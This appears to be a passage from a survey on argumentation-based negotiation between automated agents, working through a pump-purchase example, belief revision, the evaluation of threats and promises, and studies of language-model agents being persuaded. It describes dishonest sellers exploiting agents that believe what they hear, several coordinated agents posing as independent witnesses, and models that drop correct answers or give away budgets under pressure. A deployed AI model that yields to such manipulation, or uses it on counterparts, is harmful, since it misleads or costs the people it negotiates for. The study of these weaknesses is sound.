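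If cheap talk from such a seller is worthless, the buyer needs a reason to use 0.9 and 0.6 instead of two equal numbers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) provides one, which is that lying is usually possible but has drawbacks for the liar. Liars may be penalized if caught, they may have to work to falsify records, and many people dislike lying. In Kartik's model, the lying cost rises with the size of the lie, but almost every sender still exaggerates. Receivers expect this and adjust for it, so they would underestimate a sender that told the plain truth.

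Suppose that a false claim about the pump earns the seller 40 euros, and that a buyer who discovers the lie returns the pump at a cost to the seller of 200 euros. Lying then pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in five. If the buyer thinks that 60% of sellers with uncoated pumps face a chance that low, it should use 0.6 as the probability that such a seller lies. But the 40 euros depends on how readily buyers believe the claim. If they all began to treat it as proof, lying would earn more, so more sellers would lie. The buyer is therefore estimating the sellers' strategy, which can change once they learn how the buyer responds to the claim.

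### Evidence and silence

Other economists studied senders that can withhold information but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may put any true statement on the label. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller discloses, and the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

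Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The result depends on strong conditions:

- The seller has the information, and the buyer knows this.
- The seller can't make false statements, for example because buyers can check them at no cost and claim on a guarantee.
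- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- The buyer can understand the evidence and can detect when something is missing.

The last condition is especially hard to meet because, as Milgrom points out, the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

These conditions only partly hold for the pump. The manufacturer of a coated pump may never have paid for a test, so a missing certificate lowers the buyer's credence to 0.05 rather than zero. If only a fifth of sellers with coated pumps could show a certificate, the buyer's credence would fall only to 0.17. The purchase dialogue of McBurney and colleagues has no move for offering evidence, so the buyer can infer nothing from a seller's silence about certificates. Where the protocol allows it, a buyer should ask for the certificate directly, to rule out the possibility that the seller didn't think to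 mention it.

A seller can also mislead a buyer by choosing which true evidence to show. Milgrom considers a buyer that can take in only some of the available data. In one equilibrium, the seller reports its most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those. Three excellent corrosion tests are strong evidence if the laboratory ran only three, but if it ran twenty, they may be the best of a poor set. The buyer should therefore ask how many tests there were, and if it is a software agent, it can usually read them all.

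Some qualities are too expensive to check at all. Grossman suggests that a seller can then guarantee something the buyer can observe later, such as whether the product breaks down. Say that 5% of coated pumps and 50% of uncoated ones rust through within five years. A promise to refund the 760-euro price if that happens costs the seller 38 euros on average if the pump is coated and 380 if it isn't. A seller with an uncoated pump would lose money by copying the guarantee, so the buyer can learn more from it than from a plain claim. In Grossman's model, buyers assume that a seller who offers less than full cover is hiding poor quality. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product. A real seller might limit its guarantee because some buyers neglect their pumps.

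### Hiding and inventing arguments

The same incentives arise if the two agents submit their arguments to a program that computes Dung's grounded extension, because each agent still decides what to submit. Rahwan and Larson (2008) apply game theory to this problem in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*. They describe *mechanism design* as choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested agents behave in a desirable way, such as telling the truth. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can gain by being untruthful.

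The earlier example had three arguments: the certificate (a), the objection that it names an older model (b), and the notice that the laboratory has reissued it (c). If only the seller knows about (b), it will keep quiet, because (b) defeats (a). Less obviously, the seller will also keep quiet if the buyer has found both (b) and (c) by itself and the seller knows that the notice concerns a different product. Correcting the buyer's mistake would defeat (c), which would restore (b) and so defeat (a).

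In both cases the seller knows something that counts against its own argument, either directly or through a chain of three attacks. Under the grounded extension, an agent can gain by hiding an argument only if an odd number of attacks leads from the hidden argument to one the agent wants the program to accept. If the number is even, the hidden argument would have helped, as (c) helps (a).

In early work, Rahwan and Larson identified a condition under which the grounded extension is strategy-proof. They assumed that agents can hide arguments but not invent them, and that each agent wants the program to accept as many of its arguments as possible. The second assumption doesn't fit a seller well, because a seller would lose five arguments about delivery to win the one about the coating. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé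 extended the analysis to agents that care about a single "focal" argument, and gave the first analysis of agents that can lie.

Sellers usually know the weak points of their own goods, so the conditions for honesty are least likely to hold where a buyer most needs them. Lying makes this worse, because the program can't distinguish an invented notice from a real one.

### Past dealings and rank

A buyer that has dealt with the seller before can replace some of its guesses with the seller's record. Suppose the buyer's figure of 0.6 came from ten earlier cases in which a pump lacked some feature, and sellers falsely claimed the feature in six of them. The buyer then examines ten such cases involving this seller and finds one false claim. Pooling the two sets gives a false-claim rate of 7/20, or 0.35. An unsupported claim from this seller now raises the buyer's credence from 0.2 to 0.39 instead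 of 0.27.

A buyer who judges a seller's honesty by its record needs to look at cases where the truth could have hurt the sale. If all of a seller's pumps have coatings, its claims that they do will always be true, but the buyer learns nothing about whether it would admit that a pump had none. Honesty on small orders may also be a poor guide to honesty on a large one, where a lie earns more.

Older frameworks treated trust more simply. Rahwan and colleagues describe a system by Kraus and colleagues in which an agent that hears an appeal to a past promise gives the argument a "convincing factor" of 1 if it believes it made the promise and 0 if not. Sarvapali Ramchurn and colleagues let an agent's trust in its counterpart affect the probability that a proposed outcome will come about. This kind of trust is about whether the counterpart will keep its promises. It doesn't cover whether the counterpart's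 statements are true, since a seller may always deliver on time and still exaggerate what it delivers.

Sierra, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation*, drew on examples from business process management, where rank can matter as much as evidence. Their framework includes an authority graph, which records which of two roles in an organisation has more authority. One argument is preferable to another if the agents behind it have more authority. Agents can also compare the authority of groups, which lets them rank arguments that rely on statements from several agents.

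Sierra and colleagues also define a "conciliatory" agent, which accepts every appeal to authority regardless of the reason given. If the factory's head of production says that pump 40 has a coating, a conciliatory purchasing agent accepts the claim whether the reason given is that a laboratory tested it or that the pump is blue. Rahwan and colleagues object that such an agent does not distinguish a strong appeal from a meaningless one, and they consider it unreasonable to rely on authority alone.

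The objection is right about facts, but obedience makes more sense for decisions. If the head of production is entitled to choose the pump, the purchasing agent may reasonably order it without weighing the reasons. But that authority doesn't settle whether the pump has a coating. On that question, rank is relevant only if senior people are more likely to know, and a fitter who has opened the housing is a better source than a director who hasn't. An outside seller isn't part of the buyer's hierarchy, so the buyer has to rely on evidence and past dealings.

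### How language-model agents change their beliefs

A language-model agent has no explicit credence unless its designer adds one. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave each agent a "belief box", a list of statements in its prompt with a strength from 1 to 5 for each. They describe a change of belief as

new strength = old strength + λ × a

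where a is the force of the argument, which may push the strength up or down, and λ is the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. No program calculated this sum. The model read the debate and estimated its own new strength.

In one experiment, agents judged whether people in 46 workplace scenarios had broken an ethical rule. Each scenario came with a winning and a losing argument from an earlier debate. The researchers set each agent's open-mindedness to one of five levels by instruction, gave it one side's view, and had it read the other side's argument. More open-minded agents changed their beliefs more often, both towards the better-supported view and away from it, so the instruction made them easier to persuade but not better judges. This may be because λ in the formula multiplies good and bad arguments alike. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the effect of a message depends on how likely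 the speaker would be to send it if it were false.

Bilgin and colleagues also tested whether agents argue better for what they believe. In all three models tested, persuaders that held the view they were defending at strength 5 were more effective than those that held it at strength 1. In two of the models, persuaders arguing against their own stated belief did worse when that belief was stronger. A buyer can't rely on this effect for protection from an insincere seller, because the seller's designer can write the false claim into the agent's belief box.

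The experiment closest to a test of false claims used 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as chemistry and law. One agent began with the correct answer at full strength, and one or three opponents argued for the same wrong answer over four rounds. In a similar test on the ethical scenarios, between one and four opponents argued for the losing view. All the agents had the highest level of open-mindedness. The table gives the percentage of debates in which the lone agent changed its belief:

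| Model | Questions: 1 opponent | 3 | Scenarios: 1 opponent | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A single opponent persuaded two of the models to abandon a correct answer nearly one time in five. GPT-4o mini hardly ever gave way, but in the first experiment it was also the least likely to abandon a wrong view, so its firmness may not reflect good judgement.

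Bilgin and colleagues conclude that larger groups have more influence, but on the ethical scenarios their figures clearly support this only for Phi-4. GPT-4o mini also changed its belief more often as the group grew, a statistically significant correlation, but its rate reached only 0.8% with four opponents. Llama 3.3 tended to change its belief less often in larger groups. On the factual questions, all three models changed their answers less often against three opponents than against one. The researchers also cite a 2025 benchmark by Weng, Chen and Wang, in which agents often agreed with a mistaken majority, and more so as the majority grew.

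Group pressure matters in a negotiation because a seller can run as many agents as it likes. If three of them repeat the claim about the coating, a buyer that treats them as independent witnesses raises its credence in the claim from 0.2 to 0.46. Its credence should rise only to 0.27 if all three are passing on what the seller told them.

The speakers in these debates had nothing to gain, so the results do not show whether a model would trust a seller's claim less than a laboratory's. To find out, researchers could attribute the same claim to each source and compare how much the model's belief changes. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

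Bilgin and colleagues also cite Freedman and Toni (2025), who found that language models fall short of giving logically consistent probabilities. A designer can partly avoid this weakness by asking the model only how likely the seller would be to send the message in each case, and leaving the arithmetic to a program. The model could still misjudge how often sellers forge certificates. But if the program uses the same estimates to calculate the buyer's credence with and without a certificate, a missing certificate will lower that credence whenever a certificate would have raised it.

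## Working out what a message changes in the value of a deal

Suppose the buyer's agent now thinks that pump 40 probably has a coating. It still has the seller's offer stored with the old score of 0.576. Before the new belief can affect the decision, the agent has to make its other beliefs consistent with it, work out what follows, check that its goals still make sense, and rescore the offers. Researchers long neglected these steps. Amgoud and Vesic (2009), in *On revising offer status in argument-based negotiations*, observed that people had recommended exchanging arguments since the early 1990s but had done little to show how a new argument makes a rejected offer acceptable.

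### Making room for a new belief

*Belief revision* is the study of how a set of beliefs should change when new information arrives. The dominant theory, from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations:

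- *Expansion* adds a sentence and removes nothing.
- *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision can be built from the other two. If K is the set of beliefs and p the new sentence, then

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first contracts by the negation of p, then expands by p.

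Suppose a buyer believes that the manufacturer never coats pumps of a certain type and that pump 40 is of this type, which together imply that pump 40 is bare. To accept that the pump has a coating, the buyer must give up at least one of the two beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The theory therefore ranks beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation, and the buyer gives up the least entrenched first. General laws usually rank above single facts because they explain more. But if the buyer read the pump's type on its nameplate and found the rule about coatings in an old catalogue, it should probably drop the rule. It would then have to reconsider whether every other pump of that type is bare. If it decided instead that pump 40 was of a different type, the buyer would have to check whether its spare parts fit the pump.

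In the standard theory of belief revision, an agent always accepts the new sentence, which a dishonest seller could exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later versions in which the agent decides whether to accept the sentence before revising anything. In one version, the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs. A buyer could include in that set what it has read in the laboratory's own register. In another version, the agent can accept part of a message, for instance that the certificate is genuine but not that it covers pump 40.

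The agent should also distinguish learning something new about the world from learning that the world has changed. If the seller writes that its workshop coated the pump's housing yesterday, the buyer can still believe that the pump left the factory uncoated, and a photograph from last week is still accurate evidence of how the pump looked then.

An agent that works with credences adjusts probabilities instead of deleting sentences, but it also has to keep those probabilities consistent. If its credence in the coating rises, its credence that the pump will survive salt water should usually rise too.

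Pilotti, Casali and Chesñevar (2015), in *A Belief Revision Approach for Argumentation-Based Negotiation Agents*, tested the value of revision with a variant of the story about the picture and the mirror, in which the mirror agent wrongly believes that the picture agent has a nail. The picture agent asks for a nail, offers a screw in return, and explains that it would use the nail with its hammer to hang a picture. From this one message, the mirror agent drops its false belief about the nail and learns that the picture agent has a screw and a hammer and wants to hang a picture.

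The researchers generated 100 scenarios in which neither agent could reach its goal alone and each had incomplete or mistaken beliefs about the other. They ran every scenario with three kinds of agent:

| Agents revise their beliefs using | Agreements out of 100 | Average messages per agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 35 |
| The offer only | 93 | 19 |
| The offer and the reasons for it | 96 | 16 |

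Almost all the gain came from the offers. Using the reasons as well added only three agreements and saved about three messages. However, offers in this model can include knowledge, such as how to hang a mirror with a screw, so they convey more than a price and a delivery date would. Agents that reached agreement still had, on average, around 60% of the original gaps and errors in their beliefs about the other side's resources. They needed to correct only the beliefs that prevented an exchange.

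All these agents are truthful and help each other when they can, so they lose nothing by believing what they hear. But under the same revision rules, a dishonest seller could make another agent believe something false just as efficiently.

### Following the consequences

Accepting a claim affects a negotiation only if the claim has consequences the agent cares about. Vente and colleagues give the example of an assertion that A and B are allies. If A cares only about price and delivery, and none of its beliefs connects alliances to either, accepting the assertion won't change how it scores any offer.

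Now suppose A also believes that allies serve each other first in a shortage. B has offered goods that are worth 0.66 to A if they arrive on time and 0.40 if they arrive late. A had estimated the chance of on-time delivery at 0.7, which makes the offer worth 0.582. If the alliance raises that chance to 0.9, the offer is worth 0.634, which is above A's reservation value of 0.60, so A would accept it. But A would also have to serve B first. If A expects this to reduce the deal's value by 0.05, the offer is worth only 0.584 and A should still refuse it.

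No real agent can derive everything that follows from a new belief. Kraus and colleagues allow for agents that overlook consequences and therefore hold conflicting intentions. In their example, a researcher intends to finish a paper by a deadline and believes that this will keep her from attending any meetings the day before, but she still intends to go to a faculty meeting that day. A negotiating agent can reduce the work by starting from the terms in its utility function and checking which of its beliefs affect them, but it may then miss a consequence that affects its goals rather than those terms.

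Rahwan and colleagues give an example of an agent whose goals depend on its beliefs. The agent wants to go to Sydney because it believes there is a conference there, and the trip serves its more basic goal of presenting a paper. It plans to buy a ticket and arrange accommodation. Another agent can argue against the trip in several ways. It can point out that the first agent also needs a taxi to the airport. If the first agent then can't find a workable plan, it has to drop the goal. Or the other agent can mention a similar conference in Perth. The trip to Sydney is still possible, but the first agent has to compare the two plans and may go to Perth instead.

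The pump buyer could likewise learn from a message that the factory's old pump only needs a new seal. It should then reconsider whether to buy a pump at all. The repair makes walking away more attractive, so the buyer's reservation value rises. News that its second supplier has sold out would lower the reservation value. If that value fell from 0.60 to 0.57, the buyer would accept the seller's original offer, which it values at 0.576, even though its opinion of the coating had not changed.

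### Scoring the pump again

To see how the seller's messages affect the offer of 760 euros with delivery in four days, it helps to write the utility in terms of the buyer's credence c that the housing has a coating. The coating score m is c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0.4, or 0.4 + 0.6c. The price and delivery scores are both still 0.6, so

U = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6c) + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.54 + 0.18c

This reaches the reservation value of 0.60 when c is 1/3. A buyer that takes any offer better than walking away therefore accepts above a credence of 1/3 and rejects below it. With the credences that Bayes' rule gave for the different messages, the results are:

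| What the buyer has observed | Credence | Utility at 760 euros | Decision | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer only | 0.20 | 0.576 | Reject | 740 euros |
| A claim without evidence | 0.27 | 0.589 | Reject | 751 euros |
| A certificate | 0.80 | 0.684 | Accept | 827 euros |
| No certificate, though the buyer could expect one | 0.05 | 0.549 | Reject | 719 euros |

The bare claim makes the offer more attractive to the buyer, but not enough for the buyer to accept it. The claim could still close a deal at 750 euros. It would also be enough at 760 euros if it came from the seller with the better record of honesty, because that seller's word raised the buyer's credence to 0.39, which would make the offer worth 0.61.

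The buyer guessed that the probability of a misleading certificate is 0.05, but its decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. Its credence stays above 1/3 as long as that probability is below 0.4, so it can accept without settling whether 0.05 or 0.15 is correct. Checking whether a different estimate would change the decision can save an agent a lot of investigation.

Accepting the deal is still risky. It is worth 0.72 if the pump has a coating and 0.54 if it doesn't. The buyer's credence that the pump has a coating is 0.8, so the buyer sees a 20% chance of ending up worse off than with no deal.

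The agent should also rescore earlier offers. Suppose the seller had offered pump 41, which certainly has no coating, at 700 euros with delivery in five days. That deal is worth 0.595, so it was the better of two unacceptable offers before the certificate arrived, but pump 40 is clearly better afterwards. The certificate cannot change the order of two offers for pump 40, because it adds the same amount to both. For example, an offer of 800 euros with delivery in two days is worth 0.01 less than the offer at 760 euros both before and after the certificate arrives.

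This matters for agents that use the acceptance rule of Faratin and colleagues, which compares an incoming offer with the agent's own next request. If the buyer was about to ask for 740 euros, the certificate also raises the value of that request, from 0.601 to 0.709. The buyer would then send the request instead of accepting the offer worth 0.684. It has good reason to try for a lower price, but it should recognize that 740 euros, the most it could pay before the certificate, is now only an opening for further bargaining. The buyer would lose a good deal if it walked away because the seller refused that price.

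A proposal-only agent has the same utility function and can do the same arithmetic, but no message from the seller can change its credence, so it still treats a price of 760 euros as 20 euros too high.

### Threats and promises change the alternatives

The certificate changes what the buyer expects to gain from the pump. A threat instead lowers what the buyer expects from refusing, and a promise raises what it expects from accepting. Amgoud and Prade defined threats and rewards logically and gave ways to weigh them. They observed that most earlier argumentation systems had recognised only one type of argument, because their designers mainly wanted to handle inconsistent information. Rahwan and colleagues distinguish an agent that voluntarily changes its position when it corrects a mistake from one that is forced to concede under pressure.

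A threat has no effect unless the agent believes it, so the agent revises its beliefs in response to threats as well as factual claims. But the speaker controls whether a threat comes true. Claiming that the housing is coated doesn't change whether it is, whereas the seller can decide on Friday whether to carry out its threat to sell the pump to someone else.

That threat has almost no force against a buyer whose credence in the coating is 0.2. Such a buyer doesn't want the pump at 760 euros, and even a deal at 740 is worth only 0.001 more than walking away. The seller's argument about the coating gives the threat force, because once the buyer has seen the certificate, the deal at 760 euros is worth 0.684 to it, compared with 0.60 for walking away. Suppose the buyer now thinks that if it waits a week, the seller is equally likely to come down to 740 euros or stay at 760. Ignoring any loss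 from delay, waiting is worth (0.709 + 0.684)/2, or about 0.697, which is better than accepting 0.684 now. But if the seller sells the pump elsewhere, the buyer is left with 0.60. It should therefore order by Friday if it thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that the seller will carry out the threat.

### Would the speaker carry it out?

Kraus and colleagues set out what an agent should consider when it receives a threat. In one of their examples, robots collect minerals on Mars. A robot with skilled hands has to dig in a dimly lit area and asks a robot with a powerful camera to help. The camera robot refuses because it needs the time for its own digging, so the first robot threatens to smash the camera's lens.

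The camera robot first has to compare the two harms. If it would rather finish its own digging than keep its lens, it should refuse, whether or not the digger is serious. If it values the lens more, it needs to estimate whether the digger would really smash it. Under the formal rule of Kraus and colleagues, a threat is credible if carrying it out would harm the speaker less than getting what it asks for would benefit it. The camera robot would therefore judge whether the digger's gain from the help outweighs the harm to itself from carrying out the threat, such as losing any chance to borrow the camera later.

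This rule seems to compare the wrong things. Once the camera robot has refused for good, smashing its lens won't get the digger any help, and the digger will lose time and a possible partner. How badly the digger wanted help explains why it made the threat, but not why it would carry it out.

Kraus and colleagues recognise this when they discuss agents that don't remember past encounters. They argue that if carrying out a threat would leave the speaker worse off, its only reason to do so after a refusal is to protect its credibility, and it has no such reason when the opponent won't remember. Against such an opponent, a threat works only if it is *bounded*, meaning that the speaker has already made binding arrangements to carry it out and the hearer knows about them. For example, the digger might have programmed a hammer to fall on the lens at noon unless the camera robot starts to help.

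Reputation and prior arrangements matter less if the speaker would want to carry out the threat anyway. The pump seller makes money by selling to another customer, so the buyer should take the threat about Friday seriously even from a seller it has never met and won't deal with again. The buyer only needs to judge whether another customer exists.

If the hearer gives in, it adopts a new intention without adopting a new goal. The camera robot would intend to scan the digger's site only to protect its lens, and it would have to drop any of its own plans that conflict with the scan. An agent that records why it is helping can stop when the danger has passed.

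### The union and the layoffs

Kraus and colleagues work through the case of a labour union that wants a wage increase from 1 December. On 1 October, management tells the union to withdraw the demand, and threatens to lay off workers if it has to pay higher wages. The next day, the union's agent evaluates the message using the following beliefs and preferences:

- The union wants both higher wages and no layoffs, but cares more about the layoffs.
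- Withdrawing the demand would mean no wage increase and would save management money.
- Management wants to save money and does not have the goal of protecting jobs.

The union's agent concludes that the threat is credible, because management would lose nothing it cares about by laying people off. It decides not to ask for the increase and removes higher wages from its goals. It can still desire them and may make them a goal again later. If the union had cared more about wages than about jobs, it would have kept its demand whether or not it believed management.

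The example depends on a ranking of the two goals and a yes-or-no judgement of credibility. If the union used probabilities instead, it might reach a different decision from the same preferences. Suppose a wage increase without layoffs is worth 100 to the union, the present situation 60, and an increase with layoffs 20. The expected value of insisting on the increase is then 100 − 80q, where q is the probability of layoffs. The union should insist if q is below 0.5, even though it cares more about jobs than wages.

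It is also debatable whether management has made a threat. If higher wages would force it to cut staff, its message is closer to a warning about a fact, and the union should ask to see the accounts. If management could afford the increase and would lay people off as a punishment, the accounts matter less than its record and motives. Kraus and colleagues draw this distinction in another example, where one agent points out that a second agent's plan would delay a joint task. They class that message as an appeal to the second agent's interests, because the speaker would not cause the delay.

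### The rules of a working agent

Kraus and colleagues also built an agent that applies their ideas automatically. When it receives a request, it first rejects anything it is unable to do or believes to be impossible. It then uses up to three factors:

- The *collision flag* is true if the requested action conflicts with the agent's current goals.
- The *convincing factor* is normally 1 if the agent finds the accompanying argument valid and 0 if it doesn't or if there is no argument.
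- The *acceptance value* is a number that compares the agent's prospects if it agrees with its prospects if it refuses.

Rahwan and colleagues wrote that it was not clear from the paper how these factors combine, but Kraus and colleagues do provide a table with the rule. In simplified form:

| | Argument not convincing | Argument convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a current goal | Reject | Compute the acceptance value |
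| No conflict | Compute the acceptance value | Accept |

Calculating the acceptance value takes time, so the agent does it only when the other two factors don't settle the matter. It agrees if the value is above a threshold the designer sets. The agent always does the calculation for threats and promises. The program ensures this by setting the convincing factor to 1 if there is a conflict and below 1 if there isn't.

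The top right and bottom left cells are sensible, but in the bottom right cell the agent agrees too readily. If it receives a valid appeal and has no conflicting goal, it agrees without considering how much work the request involves, even though Kraus and colleagues themselves point out that every action has a cost.

The basic acceptance value is

[(N + 1)/(D + 1) + 2(N′ + 1)/(D′ + 1)] × (V + 1)/(W + 1)

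N is the number of actions in the agent's plan if it refuses, and D is the number if it agrees. N′ and D′ count only the actions that other agents would have to perform, which get double weight because persuading others takes time and may fail. V is the total value of the goals the agent will achieve if it agrees, and W is the total if it refuses. The 1s in the formula prevent division by zero. If agreeing makes no difference, the formula gives (1 + 2) × 1 = 3.

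To evaluate a threat, the agent adjusts the figures for refusing by the probability that the speaker will carry it out. It takes this probability from the share of past threats that the speaker did carry out. Consider an agent with these prospects:

| | Actions | Actions by others | Value of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| It refuses, and nothing happens | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| It refuses, and the speaker carries out the threat | 7 | 3 | 20 |

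The acceptance value is 2.49 if the speaker has never carried out a threat and 4.74 if it has carried out half of them. With a threshold of 3, the agent refuses the first speaker and gives in to the second. It begins to give in when the probability that the speaker will carry out the threat is about 14%. If it considered only the value of its goals, it would hold out until that probability reached 25%, but it also considers the extra work that the threat would cause.

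Kraus and colleagues found the form of these formulas by trial and error, so there is no particular reason to think that they weigh work against goals correctly. Past behaviour is also an incomplete guide to threats, because a speaker has to carry out a threat only when somebody defies it. If everyone gives in to a bully, there is no record of what it does after a refusal. The agent also has no record of a speaker it has just met. Estimating what the speaker stands to gain and lose, as in the Mars example, would help in both cases.

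To evaluate a promise, the agent subtracts from its own plan the work that the speaker has offered to do, again weighted by the speaker's record. Kraus and colleagues show this with two agents that move blocks on a table. Agent 2 wants Agent 1 to move block B. Agent 1 refuses because it wants the block to stay where it is, a goal it values at 5. Agent 2 then promises to move block A in the next period to a place where Agent 1 wants it, which Agent 1 values at 25. Agent 1 evaluates the promise and moves block B.

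In the next period, Agent 2 puts block A in its own preferred position and rejects Agent 1's request to move it. It keeps its promise only after Agent 1 reminds it. Agent 2 had remembered the promise but had not used it when choosing its new goals. An agent that evaluates a promise should therefore consider whether the other side will still have a reason to keep it when the time comes, and should keep a record of the promise that it can quote.

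### Fifteen language models asked for money

With these rules, researchers can trace why an agent gave in. A language-model agent may weigh the same considerations without an explicit formula, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour what affects its decisions. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) measured whether the outcome depends more on the agent making a request or the agent evaluating it.

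Fifteen agents played 1,049 games. In each game, a *holder* has won 100 dollars in a lottery and is told to keep as much as possible, though it may donate or invest if it thinks that reasonable. A *requester* tries to raise money for a cause and may use emotion, urgency or logic, but not threats or deception. Each side has up to ten turns. Every agent played every other agent in both roles, so the researchers could separate the requester's persuasiveness from the holder's generosity. Another language model read each reply and recorded any definite promise of money.

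The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, and the identity of the requester explained 2%. Most of the rest was variation between games that neither identity explained. A few unusual agents contributed much of the difference. Three holders hardly ever gave anything, and two agents that the researchers had trained to persuade gave away a great deal as holders. The split narrowed without them, but the holder still mattered more:

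| Agents included | Explained by holder | Explained by requester |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 47% | 2% |
| Without the three firmest holders | 41% | 3% |
| Without the two trained to persuade | 29% | 2% |
| Without either group | 22% | 4% |

The researchers also changed the appeals directly. In half the games the requester raised money for one person, and in the other half for a group in a crisis. The requesters wrote noticeably different messages, but holders gave similar amounts, 19.8% of their money for the one person and 22.0% for the group.

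Across the fifteen agents, holders that refused the opening request more often tended to give away a smaller share of their money (rank correlation −0.73). Holders whose first gift was 5 dollars or less went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% for those whose first gift was more than 50 dollars. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of opening requests but gave away just 10.8% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

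Training could change this behaviour in either direction. Sadab and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals. As a holder, it gave away 12% of its money before the training and 84% afterwards. They also trained a smaller model on 842 replies from two of the firmest holders, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. A company that trains a sales agent to be persuasive could therefore make the agent more likely to give away its own budget, and would not notice if it tested only how well the agent sells. However, the first result comes from a single model and training recipe, with no comparison set of dialogues that included refusals. The second comes from one small model tested against only two requesters.

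The main lesson for evaluation is that two agents can receive similar requests under the same instructions and respond very differently. A designer who wants to protect a budget should therefore test the agent that holds it, as well as filter the messages it receives. It is uncertain how far this extends to other negotiations. All the holders were told to keep the money, so part of the difference may come from how strictly each model follows instructions, and the tournament was not run with a neutral instruction.

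The tournament provides much less evidence about how models respond to sound arguments. Requesters labelled only 0.6% of their turns (about 54 of 8,999) as explicit logical argument. Far more often, they tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. They could make up the people they were raising money for, and they had no evidence that a holder could check and no way to offer an enforceable commitment. The small share of variance explained by the requester therefore doesn't show that a certificate like the pump seller's would have little effect.

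The scoring also can't distinguish good judgement from a refusal to listen. The small model that learned from the firmest holders kept all its money in 98% of its games, which counts as near-perfect performance. A buyer agent with the same habit might turn down pump 40 at 760 euros even after seeing a genuine certificate. To measure how well agents evaluate arguments, researchers would have to give some requesters good evidence and others bad evidence, and score the holders on whether they tell the difference.

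## Constructing arguments that could be sent

The certificate changed the buyer's decision, but the seller first had to identify it as a possible argument. After a refusal, an arguing agent lists candidate arguments and later selects one. It can find candidates by applying rules to its beliefs about the other side, reporting its own plan, or looking for weak points in the other side's goals.

### Rules for six kinds of argument

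The agents of Kraus and colleagues start from their own plans. When a plan includes an action that an agent can't perform itself, it asks another agent to perform it, at first without giving a reason. If the other agent refuses, the first one runs through a set of rules, one for each kind of argument. The rule for threats lets agent j threaten agent i under these conditions:

- j asked i to do action α, and i refused.
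- j believes that i has goals g₁ and g₂ and cares more about g₂.
- j believes that α would defeat g₁: Do(i, α) → ¬g₁.
- j believes that its own action β would defeat g₂: Do(j, β) → ¬g₂.
- j believes that β is a credible threat and an appropriate one.

The output is the original request with a threat attached:

Request(Do(i, α), ¬Do(i, α) → Do(j, β))

In the threat on Mars, j is the digger and i is the camera robot. Helping with the scan (α) would leave the camera robot less time for its own digging (g₁), and smashing the lens (β) would prevent it from achieving a goal it values more (g₂).

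The rule doesn't specify how j finds β. In the program that moves blocks on a table, the agent looks for a goal its opponent will have later. It prefers goals that matter a lot to the opponent, that the agent doesn't share, and that depend on actions only the agent can perform. Then it looks for an action that would prevent the opponent from achieving the goal. If the opponent wants block A in a certain place, for instance, the agent can threaten to put A somewhere else or to put another block there. If it finds no such action, it works out how the opponent could achieve the goal and threatens to undo one of the steps.

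The other five rules have the same form:

| Argument | What the speaker must believe | Example on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The speaker can serve a goal that the hearer values more than the one it would give up | The digger offers to sort the camera robot's samples from the debris |
| Appeal to a past promise | The hearer once promised this action in return for another | When the samples need sorting, the camera robot reminds the digger of its offer |
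| Counterexample | The hearer once did something else that conflicted with the goal it now gives as its reason for refusing | A navigation robot won't survey hot ground in case the heat harms its circuits, and the digger points out that it survived hotter explosions |
| Prevailing practice | Another agent did the same thing without harming that goal | The digger adds that it has withstood greater heat itself |
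| Self-interest | The action would serve one of the hearer's desires, and the hearer may not realise this | Two robots plan to dig at the same site on the same day, and one points out that half a day each would produce far more than getting in each other's way |

Some of these conditions should be stricter. The rule for past promises requires only that the hearer made the promise, not that the speaker did its own part, so a camera robot that never lent its camera could still demand help with its samples.

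The counterexample rule doesn't quite match its illustration. Under the rule, the earlier action must have conflicted with the same goal, so the speaker is accusing the hearer of inconsistency. But the explosions didn't harm the navigation robot, so the digger is offering evidence that the robot's fear is mistaken. The robot could answer an accusation of inconsistency by explaining that it hadn't known the risk at the time, but that wouldn't answer the evidence.

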